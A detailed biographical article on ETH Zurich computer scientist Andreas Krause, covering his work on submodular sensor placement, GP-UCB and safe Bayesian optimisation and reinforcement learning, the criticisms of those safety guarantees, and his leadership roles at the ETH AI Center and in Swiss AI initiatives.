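# Andreas Krause: career, research and public roles

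## From Munich to Carnegie Mellon and Caltech: the first results, 2004 to 2011

Andreas Krause is a German computer scientist who studies how machines can choose what data to gather and how they can act safely under uncertainty. He has been a professor at ETH Zurich since 2011. He did much of the work he is known for in the years just before that, as a doctoral student and then an assistant professor in the United States.

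Krause finished his Diplom, a German degree at master's level, in computer science and mathematics at the Technical University of Munich in 2004. He first came across machine learning there, according to *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021), a profile that ETH Zurich published when it gave him a research prize. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2008 under the computer scientist Carlos Guestrin. His thesis, *Optimizing sensing: Theory and applications* (2008), is about optimal information gathering, which means working out which few of the possible measurements are worth their cost.

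Collecting data was often expensive or slow. A commercial unit for monitoring drinking water sold for more than $13,000 at the time, and a robotic boat sampling a lake for algae needs time to take each reading and travel to the next. Computer scientists call the general problem active learning, which is machine learning where the system chooses which data to collect next. In the early 2000s, most methods were either rules of thumb with no guarantee or exact solvers that could not handle large cases. The papers Krause published as a student offered simple procedures with a proof that the result is never far from the best possible.

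### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

The proofs rely on a property called submodularity. Suppose a water utility can afford a few sensors for its pipe network. Sensor A would cover junctions 1 to 5, and sensor B would cover junctions 4 to 7. B covers four junctions on its own, but once A is in place it adds only two, junctions 6 and 7. A function f that measures the value of a set is submodular if a new item never adds more value to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T) whenever T contains S and the item e is in neither.

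Finding the best set of a given size is usually intractable even with this property. One network Krause worked on had 12,527 nodes, and there are more than 10^63 ways to place 20 sensors in it. The greedy rule avoids searching through them all by picking the single most valuable sensor, then repeatedly adding the one that contributes most to those already chosen. It never revises an earlier choice.

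George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this naive greedy procedure finds a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value that any set of the same size can achieve (as stated in Golovin and Krause, 2010, *Adaptive Submodularity*). The theorem holds when the measure is submodular, adding an item never lowers it, the empty set has value zero, and the only constraint is a limit k on the number of items.

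The argument starts from the fact that, at any stage, adding all k sensors of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, those k sensors together add no more than the sum of what each would add alone at that stage, so at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap or more. The greedy rule picks a sensor at least that good, so after k rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no algorithm that runs in practical (polynomial) time can guarantee a larger fraction of the optimum than 1 − 1/e in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

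For a particular problem, the greedy set can often be shown to achieve more than 63% of the optimum. Its value plus the k largest remaining gains is an upper bound on the optimum. Golovin and Krause note that this bound can be much tighter than the general guarantee, so after choosing a placement, a user may learn that it is within a few per cent of optimal.

Krause built on this theory, which others had developed. He showed that realistic measures of information meet the theorem's conditions, and then made the greedy rule fast enough for real networks. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012), first presented at a conference in 2005, was an early step. It concerns graphical models, statistical models that record which variables depend directly on which others. It gave the first efficient algorithm that selects a set of variables to observe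 and comes within a constant factor, 1 − 1/e − ε, of the most informative set. The algorithm estimates information by random sampling, which introduces the small loss ε and means that the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Krause's student work also used Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a predicted value and a measure of uncertainty for every possible input. If the inputs are points on a lake, nearby points have similar temperatures, so one reading reduces the uncertainty around it but has little effect on the uncertainty at the far shore. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) used such models to choose sensor locations. The common alternatives were to treat each sensor as covering a fixed disk, or to put sensors wherever the model was most uncertain.

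With Bilge Mutlu and others, Krause used the same approach to place pressure sensors on a chair that recognises how its occupant is sitting. Their chair told ten postures apart with 81% accuracy using about $100 of sensors, compared with 82% for an earlier chair whose sensors cost $6,000.

### Water pipes and blogs

Krause's best-known doctoral paper is "Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks", written with Jure Leskovec, then a fellow doctoral student, and Guestrin, Christos Faloutsos, Jeanne VanBriesen and Natalie Glance. They presented it in 2007 at KDD, a leading conference on data mining. The paper treats detecting a contaminant in water pipes and a story moving through blogs as the same mathematical problem, which is to choose a few nodes in a network to watch so that something spreading from one node is noticed early. Both problems can use a submodular measure of how good a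 choice of nodes is. For pipes, it might be the number of people whom early detection protects, and for blogs, how much of a story's eventual spread is still to come when one of the chosen blogs picks it up.

The water data came from the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, a competition that engineers held in August 2006. The competition supplied a realistic model of a metropolitan water system with 12,527 nodes and 3.6 million contamination scenarios, which differed in where and when the contaminant entered. Simulating the scenarios on a cluster of 20 machines produced about 47 terabytes of data. Even after the simulations were finished, a highly optimised version of the plain greedy rule took about 30 hours to choose 20 sensors.

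The remedy in the 2007 paper is called CELF, for cost-effective lazy forward selection. The example of sensors A and B can be extended with C, which covers junctions 8 to 10, and D, which covers only junction 7. In the first round A, B, C and D score 5, 4, 3 and 1, so A wins. The plain rule would now rescore all three that remain. The lazy rule uses the fact that a score cannot rise as the set grows, so every old score is an upper limit on the new one. It rescores B, which drops from 4 to 2, and then C, which stays at 3. D can score at most 1, so C wins and D doesn't need to be rescored. In a network with thousands of candidates, most can be skipped in this way. Michel Minoux had described this trick in 1978.

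The paper's headline figure was a speed-up of about 700 times over simple greedy selection. Lazy evaluation saves computing time without changing the quality of the placement, so the Allen School (2019), the computer science school at the University of Washington where Guestrin later taught, is wrong to describe this as detecting outbreaks 700 times faster. The speed-up varies widely with the problem. In the water competition, lazy evaluation cut the computing time from 30 hours to about one, and Golovin and Krause later measured factors of roughly 4 to 40 on two other sensor problems.

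Thirteen teams entered the competition, some using genetic algorithms and some relying on engineering experience alone. The organisers scored each team by counting, across 30 settings, how many of its designs no rival beat, and Krause's team scored 24% higher than the runner-up. This is probably the best evidence that the method was useful, since other people chose the test and did the scoring. There is less evidence that it was used in working water systems, since ETH Zurich credits the work with practical applications in water distribution networks but names no city or utility.

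The outbreak paper won the 2019 Test of Time Award from SIGKDD, the professional group behind the conference. The award is for older papers that have had an important effect on the field (SIGKDD, *KDD Test of Time Award*). According to the announcement carried by BigDATAwire, which lists all six authors, more than 1,800 peer-reviewed papers had cited the work.

In water security, greedy selection handles random accidents well, but an attacker who knows where the sensors are will strike elsewhere, so sensors should be placed to improve the worst case. Worst-case performance is not submodular. For example, there might be two possible attacks and three sensor sites. Site 1 detects the first attack at once but never detects the second, site 2 does the reverse, and site 3 detects both, but late. With money for two sensors, the greedy rule picks site 3 first because only that site covers both attacks,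 and it can then add fast detection for only one of them. Sites 1 and 2 together would have detected either attack immediately. In examples of this kind, the greedy rule can perform arbitrarily badly.

Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) addressed this problem in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* with an algorithm called Submodular Saturation. It sets a target score for every scenario and ignores any amount above it, which turns the task back into one that the greedy rule can handle. It then raises or lowers the target and repeats the process. In predicting acidity in a lake near Merced, California, the algorithm was competitive with the standard geostatistics method, which has seven parameters to tune by hand, and ran about ten times faster.

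### Caltech and GP-UCB

Krause became an assistant professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena in 2009. Pourbahrami, writing for Caltech's engineering division, reported that Krause had won a 2009 Okawa Foundation Research Grant for "Rigorous and Scalable Approaches for Optimized Information Gathering". A biography on the site of L4DC, a conference on learning and control, also lists a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation and a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship. It gives no year for either, but the CAREER programme is for junior faculty at American institutions, so he must have received that award before he moved to Zurich in 2011.

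He kept working with people from his student years. In *Robust Sensor Placements at Informative and Communication-efficient Locations*, Krause, Guestrin and colleagues (2010) studied where to place wireless sensors so that they collect useful readings and stay in radio contact, and built a complete system with 46 sensors. He also worked with Leskovec, who had moved to Stanford, on the reverse of the outbreak problem. In *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*, Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010) used records of when each node became infected, or picked up a piece of news, to infer the hidden network along which the infection or news had spread.

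The most influential paper of the Caltech period is about finding the highest point of an unknown function, such as the hottest spot in a building or the best settings for a robot's gait, whereas sensor placement tries to learn a whole field well. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of the function to find its best setting in few trials, which matters when trials are slow or expensive. Each trial involves a choice between exploration, trying something uncertain to learn from it, and exploitation, using what already seems best. Krause had met this tension as a student. *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, written with Guestrin, is about when choosing locations one at a time, in light of earlier readings, clearly beats fixing them all in advance.

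Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a rule they named GP-UCB, for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. The authors were Niranjan Srinivas and Krause at Caltech, Sham Kakade and Matthias Seeger, and they presented the work in 2010 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The rule is to try the input with the highest value of

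mean + weight × uncertainty

where both quantities come from the Gaussian process after all the trials so far, and the uncertainty is a standard deviation.

With a weight of 1, a candidate with a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 5.5, and a second candidate with a predicted value of 4 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 6. The rule tries the second because it might turn out to be much better. If the result is near 4, the uncertainty there shrinks, the score falls below 5.5, and the rule returns to the first candidate. With any weight under two thirds, it would have chosen the first candidate to begin with. The search tends to get stuck on a minor peak if the rule leaves out the uncertainty, and it wastes trials on uncertain but plainly poor regions if the rule leaves out the predicted value.

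The paper's main achievement was a proof about regret, which is the total reward lost, over all trials, by not having chosen the best option every time. With high probability the regret after T trials is at most a constant times

√(T × β × γ)

Here β is the square of the weight, which has to grow slowly with T, and γ is the most information that any T observations could give about the function. If β and γ grow slowly enough, total regret grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. If they were constant, four times as many trials would double the total regret and halve the average.

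In the proof, the weight is large enough that, with high probability, the true function lies within the model's error bars everywhere and at every round. The chosen input had the highest upper error bar, so that bar is at least as high as the true maximum, and the loss on the trial is at most the full width of the error bar at that input. A trial can therefore have a large loss only where the model was very uncertain, and a trial there also yields a lot of information. Since the trials can yield at most γ information in total, large losses must become rare. To show that γ itself grows slowly, Srinivas and colleagues used submodularity again. Information gain has diminishing returns, so the greedy guarantee limits how much any set of observations could reveal.

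γ grows more slowly for smoother functions. For the very smooth functions that many users assume, γ grows only as a power of log T, and the exponent depends on the number of input dimensions.

The assumptions are fairly strong. In the basic version, the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance (roughly, how similar the values at two inputs should be) the user already knows, the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and there are finitely many inputs. An extension to continuous ranges of inputs needs further smoothness. Another version doesn't assume a random draw, only that the function is smooth in a precise sense, with a known limit on its complexity. But it needs a much larger weight, and its regret bound grows like √T × γ. For rougher functions, this bound may not guarantee that the average loss shrinks. With a common model of moderate smoothness (the Matérn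 family with parameter 2.5) and two input dimensions, for example, the paper's formulas give a bound that grows slightly faster than T.

Srinivas and colleagues also tested the rule on temperatures from 46 sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and on traffic speeds from 357 sensors along a Californian highway, where the aim was to find the most congested stretch. On temperature, GP-UCB tied with an older heuristic called Expected Improvement and beat the rest. On traffic and on artificial data, another old heuristic, Most Probable Improvement, did just as well. GP-UCB therefore matched these heuristics in performance and added a guarantee that they lacked. The theory's weight was too cautious in practice. In the artificial test it starts at about 4.4 standard deviations, and the researchers got better results by dividing β by five, which lowers the starting weight to about 2.

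ETH Zurich calls this the first learning method with a proof that it effectively resolves the exploration–exploitation dilemma even in complex applications. The paper claims only the first such proof for Gaussian process optimisation with commonly used models. Proofs of this kind already existed for a finite list of options and for linear functions.

ICML (2020) gave the paper its Test of Time award, for work from the conference ten years earlier. One committee member wrote that its results "have influenced current methods of hyperparameter search in modern deep learning systems". Hyperparameters are the settings that an engineer must fix before training a model, such as the size of each update step. Bayesian optimisation suits them well because every trial can require a full training run. Several committee members also pointed to the proof technique, which later authors borrowed.

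### Choosing after seeing

Krause's other main project at Caltech, with Daniel Golovin, extended the greedy guarantee to decisions made one at a time. If sensors sometimes fail on installation, someone placing them one by one can see which have failed before choosing the next site. The goal is then to optimise a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible history, rather than a fixed set of sites. Golovin and Krause called a problem adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of an item, given what one has seen so far, never rises as one sees more. Under that condition, and if no item is ever expected to do harm, always taking the item with the highest expected benefit achieves at least 1 − 1/e of what the best policy achieves on average. The result covers medical diagnosis, where each test rules out some illnesses, and marketing campaigns in which a company gives away a product and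 sees who adopts it before choosing the next recipient. It fails where observations are valuable only in combination, such as clues to a buried treasure that are useless until one has them all, and it does not directly cover cases where choosing an item changes the state of the world. The full version appeared in a journal in 2011, the year Krause left for Zurich. There he applied the error bars of GP-UCB to safe exploration, which means learning by trial while keeping every trial within stated safety limits.

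## The research group at ETH Zurich: safe exploration, grants and collaborators

Krause joined ETH Zurich in 2011 as a tenure-track assistant professor and has led its Learning & Adaptive Systems Group since. He was a full professor by 2022, when Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause* introduced him as a jury member for a science prize. The group works on decision making under uncertainty. In a January 2018 talk, Kirschner (2018), then one of Krause's doctoral students, listed its topics as Bayesian methods, reinforcement learning, safety constraints, theoretical guarantees, submodularity, and fairness and incentives.

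Some of this directly continued Krause's American work. The European Research Council (ERC) gave him a Starting Grant, a competitive personal grant for early-career researchers, of €1,499,900 from November 2012 to October 2017 for "Large-scale Adaptive Sensing, Learning and Decision Making: Theory and Applications". According to the project summary, *Large-scale Adaptive Sensing, Learning and Decision Making*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, existing submodular methods could not track things that change over time or run across many computers. Perhaps the most serious gap was that researchers had designed them to gather data, not to make decisions with it. By the end of the project, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the group had submodular algorithms that ran on many machines at once, or on streaming data, and beat classical techniques by several orders of magnitude.

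GP-UCB, from the Caltech years, already combined gathering data with making decisions, but it allows bad trials while it learns. These are a problem when a trial means flying a drone or stimulating a patient's spine, though they are harmless when the task is to find the most congested stretch of a motorway.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of an unknown function without testing any setting whose value falls below a safety threshold. Yanan Sui and Joel Burdick worked at Caltech, and Alkis Gotovos and Krause at ETH. The user must supply at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how steeply the function can change. SafeOpt starts from the safe settings and fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives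 a lower and an upper bound on the function's value at every setting.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at a safe setting is 2, and the function changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. At distance d the value is then at least 2 − 4d, which is at least 0 when d is at most 0.5. SafeOpt can therefore certify every setting within 0.5 as safe without testing them all. If it then tests the setting at the edge and the lower bound there rises to 1, it can certify settings up to another 0.25 further out.

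A certified setting is worth testing if it might be the best one or if the result could enlarge the safe region. A setting might be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among the certified settings. As an example of enlarging the safe region, with an upper bound of 3 at the first setting, a high result there could certify settings out to 0.75. Among the settings that meet either condition, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest error bar.

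Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which applies GP-UCB inside the certified region. On artificial functions, it sometimes got stuck on a local peak because it did not test mediocre settings at the boundary that could have expanded the region.

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, every test stays at or above the threshold and the algorithm eventually finds a setting within a chosen error ε of the best one it could safely reach. The bound on the number of tests grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the error at least quadruples the bound. Because SafeOpt only explores settings it can reach safely, it will never find a higher peak on the far side of a wide unsafe valley.

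The researchers then ran SafeOpt and GP-UCB on two sets of recorded data. The first contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the person rated the film below average. The second came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, and the aim was to find electrode patterns that produce strong leg-muscle activity. GP-UCB soon broke the safety limit in both. SafeOpt explored much of the safely reachable set and very rarely recommended a film below the threshold.

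The same year, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first test of SafeOpt on a physical robot, a small commercial drone called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Felix Berkenkamp was a member of Krause's group, and Angela Schoellig led the robotics work from Toronto. They used SafeOpt to tune the drone's controller for moving one metre sideways within five seconds. Two numbers determined how strongly the drone reacted to its position and speed, and the researchers allowed 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly crash it. They counted a combination as safe if its performance score stayed above a threshold close to the starting controller's score. They used this score as a proxy for stability because an unstable controller usually performs much worse.

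In 30 flights, the algorithm tested no combination below the threshold and found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

### When the assumptions fail

If the true maximum slope in the example above is 8 instead of 4, the value half a unit away could be as low as −2. SafeOpt would still certify that setting as safe, and the user might not learn of the mistake until the crash.

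For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they considered one more number to tune, and relied on the error bars alone, set at two standard deviations on each side. The 2015 proof requires far wider error bars. For 30 trials, a 5% chance of failure and an information term γ of 1, its formula gives about 280 standard deviations. With error bars that wide, the algorithm would certify almost nothing in 30 flights. The theorem therefore did not cover the flights, though they are good evidence that the method can work on a real machine.

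*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) makes this criticism in general form, pointing out that concrete implementations typically use rules of thumb for the error bars, which invalidates every safety guarantee. Newer formulas now fix this part of the problem. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), they give valid error bars that are only slightly wider than those from the usual rules of thumb.

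Those formulas still need an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that measures how complicated the function is, and users rarely have a way to know that limit. In numerical experiments, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on this limit. The critics' alternative, LoSBO, needs only limits on the slope and the noise. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes estimating the norm from data, with its own guarantee. The disagreement is mostly over which unknown quantity an engineer can most plausibly bound. Some prior knowledge is unavoidable, since no untested setting could be certified without it.

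### From settings to actions

SafeOpt treats every trial as separate, with the machine reset after each setting is tested. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safety is harder to ensure there because each action changes the state of the system, and an action that looks harmless can lead to a state with no safe way out.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues defined safety as the ability to recover. For a given controller, the region of attraction is a set of states from which the system always returns to its goal without leaving the set. Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function, which works like height in a bowl. If every step takes the system lower, it must end up at the bottom. A learned model predicts the next state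 only within error bars, so the researchers required every state within those bars to be lower than the current one. They checked this on a grid of states and added a margin for the points in between. The system collects data only where its next state will still lie inside the region. As the error bars shrink, the region can grow and the controller can improve.

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod kept upright by a motor too weak to bring it back once it tilts past a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial controller and over a larger region, and the pendulum never fell.

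The proof assumes a controller that is already safe near the goal, a suitable Lyapunov function and reliable error bars. The experiment again used error bars of two standard deviations, which give high confidence at each state separately but not across all states at once. The grid is a more practical obstacle because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is two for a pendulum and dozens for a walking robot.

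In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues described a controller that plans a few steps ahead instead of mapping the whole region in advance. Every plan has to end in a set of states already known to be safe, so there is always a fallback if the next plan fails. They tested the controller in simulation, on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole.

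An ERC Consolidator Grant of €1,996,500, the level above a Starting Grant, paid for much of the work that followed. The project, "Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems" (RADDICS), began in January 2019, and its last reporting period ended in June 2024. The proposal on CORDIS describes SafeOpt as a breakthrough with "several fundamental limitations". It could handle only a few settings at a time, and it needed a safe policy to start from and a reset after each trial.

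The clearest practical result was on SwissFEL, a large X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Operators must adjust many settings at once without damaging the machine or losing the beam. According to CORDIS's *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a version of safe Bayesian optimisation for many settings performed considerably better there than earlier methods. The proposal also included work on the energy efficiency of solar power plants, which the last report does not mention.

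### The work in 2025 and 2026

The group is still trying to make provably safe learning practical. A safe learner should ideally check each policy against every model of the system that fits the data, but this calculation is intractable. Earlier methods, including the group's ActSafe (2025), approximated it with heuristics and lost the original guarantee.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the full check with one on a finite number of models of the system, drawn at random from a Gaussian process. Their algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a limit, by some margin, in every sampled model. With enough draws, at least one model is very likely to be close to the real system, in which case a policy that passes in all of them is also safe in reality. Among the policies that pass and would visit enough regions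 where predictions are uncertain to be informative, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough.

The number of models that must be drawn can be very large. For a system with four state variables, a norm limit of 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives at least 200 million. Vignola and colleagues call their bound conservative and report that far fewer were enough in practice. But the theorem doesn't cover a user who draws fewer than the formula requires, and the quadrotor team similarly worked outside the theory's guarantees in 2015. The theorem also still assumes the norm limit that SafeOpt's critics object to.

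In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the method kept within its safety limit in every round and came close to the best possible performance, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. The team then tried the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. The car started from a policy trained on recorded drives, improved on it, and stayed within the limit throughout three repeated runs. The car experiment used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

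The limit is weaker than SafeOpt's because it applies to the expected cost of a whole run, so an individual run may exceed it. Vignola and colleagues name this as something to improve, along with the need to reset the system by hand after each run.

Active learning has also been used to train language models. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Jonas Hübotter, Leander Diaz-Bone, Ido Hakimi, Krause and Moritz Hardt describe a way to prepare a model for a particular set of problems. The model picks practice tasks from a large collection and trains on them by reinforcement learning before it attempts the problems. Earlier methods of this kind needed worked solutions, but this one needs only a way to check whether an answer is right. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), which cites the paper, aims to work without that check as well.

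### Collaborators, honours and teaching

Berkenkamp and Matteo Turchetta were the main students behind the early work on safe reinforcement learning. Johannes Kirschner and Mojmír Mutný worked on the laser with physicists from the Paul Scherrer Institute, and CORDIS lists their joint 2022 article in an accelerator physics journal. Sebastian Curi developed H-UCRL with Berkenkamp and Krause, bringing the optimism of GP-UCB to reinforcement learning with neural networks. Jonas Rothfuss led the work on PACOH, a way to learn a good starting model from earlier, related tasks. This matters for safe exploration, whose weakest point is that its guarantees are only as good as the starting model.

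Pier Giuseppe Sessa, Ilija Bogunovic and Maryam Kamgarpour worked with Krause on settings where several learners affect one another. Krause and David Lindner studied how a system can learn what people want when nobody can specify the goal exactly.

In September 2021, NCCR Catalysis announced that Krause had received a Max Planck Fellowship, which funds a second research group for him in Germany (*Rössler Prize and Max Planck Fellowship for Prof. Andreas Krause*, 2021). According to the *Interactive Learning Group* page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that group combines reinforcement learning with causal inference, the study of how interventions affect a system. Lars Lorch and Bernhard Schölkopf have been his main co-authors on causal questions.

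Krause received the Rössler Prize, listed in the same notice, in June 2021. It is worth 200,000 Swiss francs and goes each year to an ETH professor whom the university considers a rising star. ETH Zurich calls it its most generous research award. Because the prize is internal, fellowships from the two big professional societies are better evidence of his standing elsewhere. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, named him a fellow in its 2023 class "for contributions to learning-based decision making under uncertainty", according to TMCnet's *2023 ACM Fellows*. The IEEE, its counterpart for engineers, named him a fellow in its 2025 class.

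*Prof. Andreas Krause*, a biography from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, also lists the German Pattern Recognition Award and a Kavli Frontiers fellowship of the US National Academy of Sciences, but does not give their years. The fellowship goes to young scientists who take part in the academy's symposia.

ETH students gave Krause their Golden Owl award for teaching in 2012, a year after he arrived. By 2021 more than a thousand students were attending his "Introduction to Machine Learning" course, and he had helped design the university's master's programme in data science. He and Hübotter have published the lecture notes for his more advanced course, Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence.

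## Institutions he has led or founded: the ETH AI Center, Swiss AI projects and LatticeFlow

The main organisation Krause has helped lead beyond his research group is the ETH AI Center, ETH Zurich's central hub for AI research. It opened in October 2020 with Krause as chairman and Alexander Ilic as executive director.

### The ETH AI Center

ETH wanted its AI researchers to work more closely with other disciplines, and with business, politics and the public. *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), an ETH announcement carried by the European research network ELLIS, uses newborn jaundice as an example. About 60% of newborns show symptoms, and roughly one in ten of those cases becomes critical. Light therapy treats the disease easily, but hospitals now send babies home so early that symptoms may not appear until after they leave. AI researchers and doctors at ETH built an app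 that uses four indicators to predict the disease 48 hours before the first symptoms. ETH hoped the centre would make such collaborations easier. They can be difficult because the two sides think differently and know little about each other's fields.

At the opening, Krause argued that AI research must produce reliable systems that people can interpret. He gave an economic reason as well as an ethical one: "Widespread acceptance is a key competitive advantage."

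The chairman is a professor who helps set the centre's direction, and the executive director runs it from day to day. Ilic came to the executive director's post from business. According to Berlin Science Week, he co-founded Dacuda, a computer vision start-up that the augmented reality company Magic Leap bought in 2017, and then headed Magic Leap's Swiss branch until August 2020. A job advert from the ETH AI Center (2025) gives some idea of how the two posts differ. The centre sought a co-director to manage its finances and a team of more than 20, work alongside the executive director, and help the chairman define and carry out the strategy. Since others do the daily management, a professor can chair the centre and still lead a research group.

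The centre spends much of its money for young researchers on fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, whom its core professors supervise. One early fellow, Jelena Trisovic, combined computer vision with control engineering to extend what construction robots can do. Another, Jakub Macina, worked on AI for more personalised teaching. The centre had 17 doctoral and 8 postdoctoral fellows in December 2021, funded by private donors and the Heidi Ras Stiftung, a charity (ETH Foundation, *Researchers looking into AI*, 2021). The Dieter Schwarz Foundation added money for the fellowships in 2022, as part of a larger gift that also funded new professorships (ETH Foundation, *Dieter Schwarz Foundation funds professorships and talented researchers at ETH Zurich*, 2022).

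The centre also incubates AI start-ups and runs joint projects with companies and outside researchers. Another ETH AI Center job advert, *Academic Programs Lead*, describes academic programmes that by 2026 included grants of computing time, an exchange with Stanford University, help with writing large funding proposals, and courses in AI engineering and entrepreneurship.

The centre grew quickly at first. The ETH Foundation counted about 102 professors from all 16 of the university's departments in December 2021, and by February 2025 the centre put the number at over 120, along with more than 1,500 doctoral students and postdocs. Growth seems to have levelled off since then. The ETH AI Center's *Industry Partnership Lead* (2026), an advert from April 2026, lists over 110 professors, and one from May lists over 120 again. The 29 professors in the 2020 announcement were only the core members,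 and the later totals probably include associates, so 29 is not a good baseline. The totals are also a poor guide to the centre's size as an employer, since most of the professors belong to their departments and the centre's own team is far smaller.

It is unclear whether Krause still chairs the ETH AI Center. INSAIT's biography of him, online in March 2026, calls him the centre's chair, but it is undated and also lists a post at the Swiss Data Science Center that he has since left. Several other biographies call him the "founding chairman", which would be true even if he no longer had the job. In July 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* page listed him as a voting member for the ETH AI Center. That doesn't show whether he still chairs the centre, because the seat is on another body's committee and two other ETH professors have the same title there.

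Krause was certainly chairman when the centre opened, and he still represented it in mid-2026, but its job adverts don't make clear whether he was still chairman. One from February 2025 mentions a chairman without naming him. In May 2026 the ETH AI Center (2026) advertised for an assistant to the executive director and co-director without mentioning a chair, but there was little reason to mention one in an advert for that job.

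### ELLIS and the Swiss Data Science Center

A month before the centre opened, Krause took on a related post in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. Researchers founded this network in 2018 to keep machine learning talent in Europe and help the continent compete with the United States and China. Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020) lists the network's first 30 local sites, called units, and gives Krause's name for the one in Zurich.

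A committee of scientists from several countries chose the ELLIS units for the quality of their research. Together the units committed about €300 million over five years, an average of €10 million each. A fifth of the money was for activities across the network, such as exchanges, workshops and joint research programmes. The rest stayed with the units, so joining ELLIS mostly meant connecting research that a university was already paying for or planning. By 2025 the network had grown to 42 units in 17 countries, according to its annual report.

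The ELLIS unit in Zurich and the ETH AI Center are largely the same organisation. ELLIS's *Unit Zurich* page describes it as "implemented through the ETH AI Center", and ELLIS lists Ilic as the unit's coordinator. Units must reapply after five years, and ELLIS announced in April 2026 that it had extended 25 of them. The 2020 list is good evidence that Krause led the unit when it began, but not of who directs it now.

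Krause was formerly academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center, a joint centre of ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. The centre's data scientists work with researchers and outside organisations. It now lists him among its alumni but gives no dates. Falling Walls still listed him as co-director in 2022. So did a conference profile, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Professor Andreas Krause*, which must date from late 2023 or later because it mentions his appointment to a United Nations advisory body. He may therefore have held the post until at least then, unless the organisers used an old biography.

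### The Swiss AI Initiative and Apertus

ETH and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The initiative aims to make its models openly available where possible. It covers uses in health care, science, education, robotics and sustainability, among others, and includes researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions.

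Training such models takes far more computing power than a university group normally has. The initiative began with 10 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Its main machine is Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) with more than 10,000 GPUs. The initial allowance would run 10,000 GPUs for about six weeks.

The two universities later created the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, both universities have equal numbers of people on every supervisory, management and research body. Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, his counterpart at EPFL's AI centre, are the executive co-directors. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, allocated 20 million Swiss francs to the initiative for 2025 to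 2028, and the universities and outside funders also contribute. The institute also trains specialists, since by some estimates only a few hundred people in the world know how to develop the largest models.

Krause's documented role in the initiative is as a member of its steering committee, which sets the strategy, chooses research areas and allocates resources. In July 2026 he was one of six voting members, three from ETH and three from EPFL, so neither university could outvote the other. CSCS had an observer. According to an earlier page from the Swiss AI Initiative, the committee could also appoint the scientific leads for each area. Because computing time is so scarce, how the committee allocates it strongly affects what researchers can build.

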